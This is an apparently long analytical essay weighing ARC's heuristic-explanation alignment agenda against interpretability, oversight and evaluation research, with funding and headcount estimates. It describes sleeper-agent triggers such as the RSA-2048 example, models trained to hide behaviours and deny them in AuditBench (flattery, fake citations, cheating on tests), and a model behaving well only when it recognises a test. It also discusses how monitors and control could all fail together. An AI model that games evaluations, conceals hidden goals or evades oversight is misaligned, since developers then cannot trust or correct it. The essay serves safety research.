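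When he wrote, ARC expected to treat some facts of pure logic as inexplicable, such as the rule that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano later called this scary, because if ARC can accept the queen's value without explanation, it could accept the model's honesty the same way. In comments on the posts in 2026, he said that ARC had abandoned the idea. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, and do so more accurately than by playing a set of games. The only facts it may leave unexplained are those that come from data with an unknown source.

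ARC would look for the simplest facts about the data from which it could derive the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network, whereas "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. No sensible learning method would therefore adopt the hypothesis that the world only ever supplies inputs on which the model behaves well, although it could conceivably be true. The good behaviour would have to follow from an analysis of the network instead.

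This is a good way to decide where to draw the line, because nobody has to draw it by hand, but it depends on there being simpler facts to find. Christiano expects them in any model that does interesting internal work, since its planning, memory and inference turn simple facts about the world into complicated behaviour. ARC has not tested this expectation and does not plan to until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

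A reader proposed avoiding the problem by having a second neural network generate the inputs from random numbers, which would make the whole question mathematical. But the generator would need training on real data, so explaining it would raise the same difficulty.

### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi also feared that a search for explanations would run out of computing power before it reached anything important. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned any connection between the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. A search that favours better explanations might therefore use its computing power to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model has not learned. There is no limit to how much computing power such detours could take compared with training the model,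 and the search might run out before it explained the parts that matter for deception.

In 2025, ARC hoped to solve this with a scoring rule that would favour the most important facts, but it did not have one. One defender of the plan argued that ordinary training has the same problem and solves it without anyone deciding which facts a model should memorise. The comparison is imperfect because training keeps whatever improves the model's performance, whereas the search would have to pick out scheming even if it didn't improve performance.

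Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to allocate effort in this way. It now wants a single explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned. ARC would leave the endless unstructured details to the estimator, which would become more accurate the longer it ran. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question.

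The change also helps with timing. Developers use much of their computing power on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and at that point nobody knows which behaviours will matter later. Matolcsi found it daunting that ARC would have to produce an explanation during pre-training that could later cover any behaviour of interest. If ARC explains the whole model instead, nobody has to choose a behaviour in advance. ARC would still have to be present from the beginning, so if a company only does further training on a model it built years earlier, ARC may have to ask it to start from scratch.

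ARC still has to decide which facts about the world to learn. Christiano wants to learn everything that helps predict how well the model does in training, which should include at least whatever the model could have learned. This problem is smaller than the original one but still not trivial, because a fact that matters only in a rare catastrophe may hardly affect performance in training.

### Tools, people and other agents

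When a model runs code or searches the web, its success partly depends on things outside it. ARC used to say that an explanation had to cover only as much about them as the model has learned. Matolcsi could not see how this fitted with ARC's insistence on explaining why the model actually succeeds, rather than why it believes it will. Christiano's answer is to train separately on predictions to learn facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives correct results. The explanation would take those facts as given and derive the model's actual success from them.

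Some explanations also rely on somebody's goals. A shopper expects to find food on the shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. Often there is no other concise way to explain what people do. But suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and we explain why the diamond appears on the cameras by saying that the AI is competent and wants it to appear there. This explanation would be equally true if the AI had stolen the diamond and hacked the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job. Matolcsi never learned how much explanation by goals ARC would allow.

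Christiano agrees that an AI that builds another AI cannot be sure the new one is aligned, and does not claim that ARC would change this. ARC would try to give AIs that do research good alignment techniques, as it does for human researchers, but these AIs might still fail. This reply narrows what ARC promises but leaves open how much an explanation may assume when an AI acts through people.

### Recognising an unusual reason

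Even if ARC had explanations, it would still have to use them to make AI safer. One proposal is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post of his sequence, Matolcsi doubts that the method could catch deception without constant false alarms.

Suppose that in all the training examples the cameras show the diamond because it is still in the vault. A robber then attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but it is hard to say it is safe for the usual reason. Others at ARC agreed that a case this outlandish would probably cause a false alarm. Matolcsi expected one even if the robber only brought a slightly different drill, though he doubted that the disagreement meant much while nobody had an algorithm.

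ARC replied that hacking the cameras is fragile, because undoing part of the hack can make the cameras disagree. If the AI hacked two cameras, undoing half of its actions may leave one showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. If it protected the diamond honestly, undoing half of its actions may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. A detector could therefore look for partial versions of the AI's plan that would produce contradictory pictures.

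Matolcsi thinks this is clever, but he has several doubts:

- Nobody knows how to remove part of an AI's plan in a principled way, and he does not see why heuristic arguments would help.
- The number of partial plans doubles with each action, so ten actions give 1,024 of them and thirty give about a billion. He expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
- If the AI hires people to hack the cameras, carrying out only part of its plan is unlikely to produce contradictory pictures.
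- If the robber also attacks the cameras, an honest AI looks guilty, because undoing half of its defence leaves half of the cameras hacked. ARC accepted this and had no solution.

Checking whether a model is acting for its usual reason may not detect a sudden betrayal. If the model behaved well in training because this helped it gain power later, it would be acting for the same reason when it turned on its developers. A definition of "the usual reason" narrow enough to exclude the betrayal may also exclude a lot of harmless behaviour.

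ARC also worked on an easier case, in which a slow but trusted model defines the right answer and the task is to notice when a faster, untrusted model would give a different one. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this case. A strong chess network will often choose the same move as a program that searches through every possible continuation, but he cannot imagine how anyone would match parts of the network to parts of the search. Christiano's recent comments suggest a way to avoid the matching. One could use the estimator to predict how likely the network is to win a particular game, and the estimate should be lower in games that the network is not trying to win. But this requires a full explanation of the network, so the difficulty of finding explanations remains.

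There is little experimental evidence on anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found detectors that did well on some tasks, but none that worked across all the models and tasks tested. The detectors did not have the kind of explanations ARC hopes for, so the result shows that the problem is hard but not whether ARC's approach would solve it. ARC has argued that it could test its approach on models with known backdoors (hidden triggers that change their behaviour) once it can find heuristic arguments.

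Winer writes in his account for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that he cannot begin to explain how anomaly detection would work, and he has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues still think it is possible. ARC has mostly put it aside for now, and Winer lists it as an optional part of the pipeline.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Without anomaly detection, ARC would have to rely on estimating the probability of rare failures. Matolcsi's third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, begins with an example in which a model becomes dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts in a trillion. If the same two prompts have all three, the rate is two in 10,000, which is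 25 million times as high. Whether the properties occur together depends on the people who write prompts, so nobody can find out from the network alone.

ARC usually replied that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model knows. Matolcsi thinks this standard is reasonable but expects it to rule out a more ordinary use of the method, which is predicting how often a model will misbehave by accident, because the model generally does not know this either. He also never understood one sense in which ARC used "know". In a simpler sense, a scheming model might represent a probability while it plans, but extracting that probability is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

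Developers could also use the estimates for training without taking the numbers literally. One system would look for types of input on which the estimated risk was high, and training would then reduce that risk. Matolcsi thinks simple versions of this are promising. He has doubts about the full version, because a scheming model could wait for a signal that nobody can include in training.

In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number too large for today's computers to factor. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester would have to guess them, and a random number of the right length would be correct less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Even a very good estimate of the risk would be so small that ordinary errors would exceed it, and training would probably not remove the model's plan to misbehave.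 ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need more sophisticated methods, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can make such estimates. His example is estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". That ending could come about in so many unlikely ways that he cannot see how to add up their probabilities. ARC would again reply that it needs only as much information as the model contains.

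ARC's experiments have been disappointing so far. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) compared two types of method on small language models. One, inspired by heuristic arguments, models the network's internal activity as a probability distribution and extrapolates from it to rare outputs. The other, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output. The first type did better than simple random sampling but worse than importance sampling. Matolcsi regards this as a negative result, though not a conclusive one.

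Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* for continuing to look inside the model, because a deceptive model might behave normally until its input indicates that the year is 2032, and tests of its outputs alone might never reveal this. His team's models had one to four layers and were not deceptive, which is the easiest case for a search. The experiments show that ARC had not yet built a competitive method, but they are weaker evidence about the hidden triggers that motivate the work.

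### Where the remaining difficulty lies

Under Christiano's replies, ARC no longer has to decide which parts of a computation deserve an explanation. The value of a chess queen needs an explanation, and ARC no longer needs a rule to stop the search from rediscovering gravity. But ARC now has to explain everything a model has learned, using an amount of compute comparable to training it, and can no longer excuse a failure by calling something inexplicable. Christiano acknowledges that the agenda now looks much more ambitious, but he thinks its later steps look much more plausible. He also finds ARC's new answers easier to falsify.

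He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail even on networks in well-defined computational settings with no real-world data. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* are test cases of this kind. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Matolcsi had worried that this work would avoid the questions he cared about most, although he said that a method that worked on several different tasks would impress him. Under the new plan, this work directly tests the step that Christiano considers hardest.

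The replies do not solve the problem of false alarms or the RSA-2048 example. It is also unclear how Matolcsi would rate the new plan, because his 0% estimate was for an earlier one. When Christiano posted his update, Matolcsi thanked him and said he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it usefully.

### Value short of the full goal

ARC's research could be useful even if its ambitious goals are out of reach. In a reply to Matolcsi, Hilton wrote that the best case for the agenda rests on an intermediate result, a formal framework for heuristic arguments developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expects such a framework to be useful for something, and probably for quite a lot, just as a complete understanding of a network through interpretability would be. On this view, anomaly detection and low probability estimation serve to prove the concept and refine the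 plan, and ARC can revise them.

Hilton took several of Matolcsi's objections seriously. He was most worried about false alarms, small estimates "lost in the noise" and empirical regularities. He also agreed that the more limited goal is very ambitious.

Matolcsi replied that the intermediate goal would be exciting but would not avoid the problem of real-world data. He challenged Hilton to name a version of the goal that avoided that problem and would still have many applications. He was not very excited by explaining a few networks one at a time, so that would not count.

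After discussing this with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception they found was estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they did not find it compelling. The model would still have learned from real data, so ARC would have to separate what mattered for the catastrophe from everything else it had learned. ARC might need facts about the world even to explain the formal event, and an answer restricted to formal cases would be less valuable.

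Hilton still thought it would be easier to start with a framework, because the questions about data would become more concrete once it existed. But he had moved towards Matolcsi's view and agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent. This considerably weakens the case for intermediate value. A framework that works only in formal settings would be a mathematical achievement, but its practical value would still depend on answering the questions about data that Hilton had hoped to postpone.

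Matolcsi is more optimistic about by-products, a more modest source of value. He sees a decent chance that ARC will find a useful empirical technique along the way, much as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler parts. He thinks such a technique is most likely to come from work on anomaly detection. If ARC finds one, he wants people to judge it by the same standards as other interpretability researchers and not to hold its failed grand plan against it. However, he thinks that pursuing an unlikely plan in the hope of by-products is a suboptimal way to make AI safer. He believes that ARC's researchers agree and would do something else if they shared his view of the plan.

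### Combining the probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of ARC's four claims gives the probability that all four are true only if the claims are independent, and they probably are not. If each claim had a 50% chance (all the figures in this subsection are illustrative), multiplying would give about 6%.

Suppose trained networks are equally likely to be fairly orderly, in which case each claim has a 90% chance of being true, or a mess, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each claim by itself still has a 50% chance. But the chance that all four are true is about 33%, more than five times the product of their separate chances, because the claims tend to succeed or fail together. Christiano's remark that ARC would probably fail in computational settings if it fails at all implies such a connection. To avoid treating the claims as independent, one should estimate how likely each step is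 given that the earlier ones have worked.

Even if the steps are strongly correlated, the chance that all of them succeed cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. Christiano's own odds for finding explanations therefore put the overall chance below 50%. Someone who thinks one necessary step is hopeless can reasonably put the overall chance near zero, whatever the odds of the other steps.

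A different error is to treat alternatives as though they were all necessary, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose ARC has a 25% chance of being able to explain models trained on real data, and that if it can, low probability estimation has a 40% chance of working and anomaly detection a 15% chance. If the two are independent, ARC's chance of success is 1.5% if it needs both and about 12% if either is enough. If either is enough but anomaly detection works only when low probability estimation does, the chance is 10%, and anomaly detection adds nothing. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether anomaly detection is optional, as Winer describes it.

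Multiplying the probabilities of the four claims can also give too high a figure, because the claims leave out the step of defining the behaviour that training should reward.

The published estimates are judgements of the whole plan, and the people who made them are not a neutral sample. Matolcsi reports estimates of 10–20% from people who had chosen to work at ARC. His own estimate is near zero, and he left because he did not believe in the plan. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but thought that raising his estimate out of caution would only "Pascal-mug" him into working at ARC, meaning he would work there because of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

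His objections are a good reason to doubt the upper end of ARC's range, particularly since anomaly detection is still undefined and ARC had no solution for hidden triggers like the RSA-2048 factors. They do not justify an estimate close to zero, because most of them show that ARC lacked a method in 2025, and ARC has since replaced the part of the plan that he expected to fail. ARC still needs to show that it can find complete explanations for small trained networks.

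## What interpretability, oversight and evaluation work adds

ARC cannot yet explain small trained networks, while empirical alignment researchers already get results on models with billions of parameters. Those results are worth less if the methods stop working on more capable systems. The comparison therefore depends on how much another researcher or dollar would add to each agenda, and on where each agenda's methods are likely to fail.

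### Finding hidden behaviour

One way to test interpretability tools is to hide something in a model and see whether the tools help an investigator find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams investigated it without knowing the objective, and three found it. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator, since it can start afresh each time.

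Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a milder method on one of each pair and a stronger method on the other.

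The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, and a second AI model judged whether any of them was right.

When it could only talk to the models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which has another model write many varied prompts and collects the responses, raised this to 58.0%. This tool does not look inside the model at all. The five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did less well:

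- On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models that had learned from conversations and received the milder training, they made almost no difference.
- On models that had received the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3.5 and 4 percentage points.

Interpretability tools did help in particular cases. One group of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed that the model's internal activity was related to regulation and criticism of government. The agent found it in 15 runs with each of two tools that only generate prompts.

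These figures show unusually directly how much more work can achieve. The technique behind the best tool didn't help when the agent had to write its own prompts, and the agent often didn't use it. Automating the prompts added about 23 points. Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents, where the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. Its average on the other half of the models works out at about 31%.

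The tools helped little on the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that nobody knows which of the four kinds a future frontier model would most resemble. Their models may also be too easy a test, because a behaviour added deliberately in a short burst of training may leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself.

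Some failures came mainly from how the agent used the tools. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed the hint, so this type of interpretability could improve as AI does. ARC's tools would be less prone to this problem, because ARC wants them to produce a number that an algorithm can use rather than a clue that somebody has to interpret.

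### What sparse autoencoders achieved

A sparse autoencoder is meant to translate a network's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise. Each neuron usually takes part in many concepts, so looking at single neurons explains little. The autoencoder learns many more components than there are neurons and represents the activity at any moment as a combination of a few of these components. Researchers hoped that each component would correspond to one concept.

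In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helped with the practical task of recognising harmful requests, even when users had disguised them. They compared probes that used the autoencoder's components with an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The hardest test used 3,850 more, from different datasets and with disguises the probes had not seen.

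The linear probe did better than the autoencoder on the unfamiliar examples, scoring about 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The team had expected the reverse, because a probe limited to a few meaningful components should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. A probe using a single autoencoder component could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about twenty could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

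The autoencoder did help the team find a mistake in the data. One of its most useful components responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless examples. The team removed this pattern before comparing the autoencoder with the linear probe. That also helped the probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. The autoencoder's advantage in finding such patterns may be small, though, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could identify them about as well.

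Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority because several other groups had also reported disappointing results. They didn't claim that the technique was useless, which one experiment on one task couldn't show. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later also got a disappointing result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built an artificial case in which they knew all the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

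### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The disappointment led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change its aims, as Nanda (2025) explained in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of powerful AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which use today's models to stand in for the real problem. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail.

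In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team says it learned little about autoencoders from its earlier measure of success, which was how accurately they reproduced a network's activity. A perfect score would have been excellent, but nobody knew how much an improvement short of that was worth. The team still regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but argues that an additional interpretability researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on proxy tasks. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote more bluntly that the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

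Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that such reports are greatly exaggerated. He says researchers are finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, that are simpler and more faithful to what the network does. One sign that a circuit is faithful is that the network can still do the task without its other parts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe Gao's plan as starting with loose measures of this kind and tightening them as the methods improve. According to their survey, supporters of the ambitious approach believe that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception. They also report that Gao admits current tools fall far short of complete understanding.

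Another objection is that proxy tasks favour the wrong research. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, interpretability has to compete with methods that avoid the extra work of looking inside the model. Researchers then keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding. This objection applies to *AuditBench*. Its designers checked that every model displayed its hidden behaviour in suitable situations, so an investigator who asked the right questions could always see it. Looking inside should matter most for a model that behaves well until some rare event, because questioning it before then would reveal nothing.

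A Google DeepMind team says a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. The team also warns that people can overfit to a proxy. Where today's models offer only very poor proxies, it usually recommends waiting for more capable models. It differs most from Christiano on this recommendation, because he expects too little time to start an ambitious project after existing methods break down. If he is right, researchers who wait for a good proxy may start too late.

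Christiano would judge ambitious interpretability by the same standard as ARC's work, and he thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls his preference for ARC his "own biased view" and says he understands why people have turned to something more pragmatic. He doubts that any current interpretability method can explain even the AlgZoo models.

Ambitious interpretability seems to belong in the same group as ARC's programme, since both have a small chance of a large payoff and both need trained networks to contain structure that someone can find. The failure of sparse autoencoders is therefore weak evidence against ARC's programme too. It is only weak because sparse autoencoders are meant to find a short list of concepts that people can recognise, while ARC doesn't need its explanations to be readable. More modest, pragmatic interpretability belongs with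 evaluation and oversight, where researchers can expect steady but limited gains.

### Supervising more capable models

The linear probe that beat the autoencoders is also a success for oversight. It reads activity that the model produces anyway, so running it takes very little extra compute, and Smith and colleagues expect that developers could use such probes today to watch for unsafe behaviour. More work of this type would probably produce useful results quickly.

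But a probe needs labelled examples. The team could collect thousands of harmful requests because people can recognise them. Nobody has thousands of examples of a capable model secretly working against its developers, and a probe trained on simpler lies might miss the ones that matter. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions. It would do very well on a benchmark but fail against strategic deception.

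Anthropic gave its AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is easy to score because researchers have the correct answers even though the weaker supervisor doesn't. People supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have the correct answers, so the methods would have to work equally well where nobody could check the results.

Oversight can also get worse from one model to the next. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this chain of thought. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitorability, roughly how much an overseer can learn from this text, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Progress on such a method may therefore not last, and some of the next researcher's effort may go into recovering monitorability that an earlier model had without extra work.

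*AuditBench* also shows that training can make models harder to investigate. The stronger of its two training methods, which directly penalised confessions, reduced them the most and produced the models that were hardest to investigate. The researchers wanted this because they needed difficult test cases. A developer who penalised every visible sign of bad behaviour could get the same result by accident, which is what Christiano fears from current training.

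### When models recognise a test

Evaluations give developers information they can act on before releasing a model, but the information is reliable only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Google DeepMind recounts that in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and when it noticed, it chose the most ethical action.

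Interpretability researchers at Anthropic partly corrected for this. They compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers' understanding of the model's internals remained very incomplete. Google DeepMind considers this a good example of what pragmatic work can do. It rescued an evaluation of a frontier model while the result could still affect what the developer did.

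The 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the researchers reduced the model's awareness of being tested but didn't remove it, and changing its internal activity could have had side effects. More tests would not have made the original 0% more reliable. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a million tests that it recognises will give the same result as a hundred. ARC hopes to avoid this weakness of sampling.

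Christiano adds that good evaluation results could be a sign of misalignment. A model that pursues only reward may misbehave in tests and reveal the problem. A model that pursues a long-term goal of its own might try to look aligned in every evaluation so that developers deploy it as widely as possible. Developers would see the better results as an improvement and keep training it.

Evaluations also tend to find the failures their designers thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in a range of scenarios. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the summaries, it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on models that defer to users' mistakes, up from 17, but its successes on models that care strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes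 sabotage, and many of the agent's questions pursued ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Better scenarios would help and would be quick to write, but they would still cover only failures that somebody had imagined.

### How existing methods could fail together

Interpretability, oversight and evaluation have different weaknesses, which might suggest that a model would have to defeat each of them separately. Christiano argues that they could all fail together. His argument runs as follows:

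1. One large group of methods tries to shape generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. These methods assume that developers can improve this behaviour by adjusting the details of training. But very capable models might learn to do whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers arrange those details. None of the methods would then work.
2. Monitoring and control try to prevent harmful actions. They assume that people can recognise a harmful action, at least when someone points it out. As models become more capable, people will depend on AI advisers that they can't fully trust, and may be unable to tell a real warning from a false alarm.
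3. Evaluation and most interpretability detect misalignment but don't remove it. A developer who detects a problem has to respond with better training or tighter control, and both may already have reached their limits.
4. The developer could also stop, but other developers would have to stop too, and Christiano expects a long delay to be difficult and quite possibly to fail.

If the assumptions in the first two steps are both false, adding more methods of the same kinds won't help much. The existing work would then mainly give researchers more time to find a different approach.

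The second step is the most secure. Christiano observes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control usually expect them to break down at some point. People disagree about whether this will happen before or after AI becomes broadly superhuman, and nobody knows. The first step is more speculative. Christiano says it is unclear whether more of today's training would reliably produce models that pursue reward. He gives reasons to take the possibility seriously, but no experiment has shown that adjusting the details of training makes no difference.

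The third step of the argument undervalues detection. A developer who could reliably detect misalignment could train many models in different ways and keep one that passed. Without such a detector, nobody could tell which changes to training had worked. The result would still depend on training, because detection helps only if different training methods produce different behaviour, as the first step assumes. A developer who keeps discarding the models that fail may also end up with a misaligned model that the detector misses.

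ARC's approach is meant to work even if every competitive model learns to game its training. Most methods reward good performance in training and adjust the set-up in the hope that the model will behave well elsewhere. ARC instead wants to calculate how the model would behave elsewhere and use the result to train it.

ARC's approach is not fully independent of the other methods. As Christiano acknowledges, the facts that ARC learns about the real world would have to hold in new situations. ARC would also need investigators who can recognise harm. It therefore avoids most of the problem in the first step but shares part of the problem in the second.

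### The case for better implementation

Even if the whole argument is sound, the next researcher might do more good by improving existing methods, which could fail merely because developers use them badly. Christiano counts this among the main arguments against working at ARC. He adds that the danger from such failures is great enough that a technical person should by default try to reduce it.

The argument is strong because much of the necessary knowledge already exists. In the studies above, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues greatly improved an auditing technique by automating its use, and Smith and colleagues found that one of the simplest probes beat a method the field had invested heavily in. Researchers can make such improvements without waiting for a theoretical breakthrough, and they soon find out whether they work.

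In the illustrative figures used earlier, 10 percentage points of takeover risk came from futures in which existing methods could have worked. A project with similar resources would match ARC's 0.4 points if it removed 4% of that risk. If better implementation could prevent only half of those takeovers, because the rest had other causes, the project would have to prevent 8% of the preventable half. Neither target seems absurd for a good team that works closely with a leading developer, but a team that developers ignored would not reach either one.

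Persuading developers may be the hardest part. An outside group can publish a better monitor, but it can't make a company run it or delay a release because of the results. ARC would face the same difficulty if its research succeeded, and its methods would probably require larger changes to training. But ARC can do most of its research without a developer's cooperation, whereas improving implementation requires cooperation from the start. The people best placed to improve implementation often already work at the companies or can influence them, and they may not be the people who would be most useful at ARC.

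### Doubts that today's techniques scale

The case for better implementation assumes that some alignment techniques are worth implementing. The reader who challenged Christiano about deployed techniques doubts this, arguing that today's models behave much as one would expect if companies had trained them only to be useful. The reader also claims that the recent hacking incidents happened at roughly similar rates in all models, although the developers differed considerably in their methods and investment.

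If true, this is good evidence against the methods, because companies that make heavy use of a technique that works should get different results from companies that don't. But the reader offered it as an impression, without figures. A fair comparison would have to account for how much each company used its models, what access it gave them and how carefully it looked for incidents. A company with better monitoring might even report more incidents.

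Christiano did not dispute the claim about incidents. He uses "shaping generalisation" mainly for research that finds out how some detail of training affects behaviour in new situations, provided that developers can change that detail without making the model less competitive. The reader thinks very little current work fits this description. The reader also sees only a very weak case that trial and error with rewards could align a superintelligence, but does not rule it out, and would be more hopeful if developers went much more slowly.

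Developers took weeks to notice that their models were hacking other companies, and both sides can use this fact to support their case. It shows that companies were not properly using even the oversight they had, so there should be easy improvements left to make. Those improvements would help to catch today's models, but they would help much less with a model whose harmful actions people could not recognise even after someone had pointed them out.

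## Neglectedness and the case for a mixed portfolio

Improving oversight would compete with ARC for some of the same people and money. One reason to give ARC a share anyway is that very few people work on its problems, so an additional researcher may contribute more there. Another is that its methods might still work if a single problem made every other approach the field is trying ineffective.

### From neglectedness to marginal value

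Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, developed the framework around 2013. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt devised a quantitative version in late 2014, in which each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
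- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is the marginal value.

Adding one researcher enlarges a team of five by 20% and a group of a hundred by 1%. This favours the team of five only if a given percentage increase achieves about as much in both places. That is true under logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of a problem. If r researchers solve a share a + k ln r, the next one adds about k/r, so a researcher who joins a field twenty times as large adds about a twentieth as much. For example, if each doubling solved 5 percentage points of the problem, the sixth researcher would add about 1.3 points and the hundred-and-first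 about 0.07.

Mathematics offers some evidence for returns of this kind. *Most problems don't differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)* points out that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. But each of those proofs is a success by itself, whereas ARC needs a series of results that build on each other, with most of the value coming at the end. If the work needs at least eight people to produce anything useful, the sixth adds nothing unless two more follow. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", meaning the effect of existing work on the value of additional work, partly to handle cases where returns increase.

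Logarithmic returns also depend on somebody knowing how to start. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* lists the lack of a feasible plan as one reason a problem might be far less tractable than others. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, made roughly this complaint about ARC in 2025. If he is right, doubling ARC's staff might achieve less than a twentieth of what doubling an empirical agenda would, and the advantage in the example would disappear.

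### Counting people and money

Nobody keeps an official count of alignment researchers. One public survey from 2025 gives these estimates:

| Agenda | Full-time workers | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's agenda) | 1–10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how systems form concepts) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | 44 |
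| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Control (getting safe work from untrusted models) | 5–50 | 22 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 17 |
| Evaluations of capabilities | 100+ | 34 |
| Evaluations of scheming | 30–60 | 7 |

The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. Some people appear under several headings, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The ranges are wide even for small groups. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* listed one theoretical group as having 1–10 workers, and the group's leader corrected this to two.

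A separate count from September 2025 found about 620 full-time workers at organisations focused on technical AI safety. Its entries add up to 122 people at interpretability organisations, 100 at evaluation organisations, 15 at groups working on control or monitoring, and 12 at theoretical groups, four of them at ARC. But each organisation has only one label, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count towards interpretability and none towards oversight. One organisation appears twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40. An academic reader replied that his group had about 18 technical researchers, not 10, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and many people who work on safety under another name.

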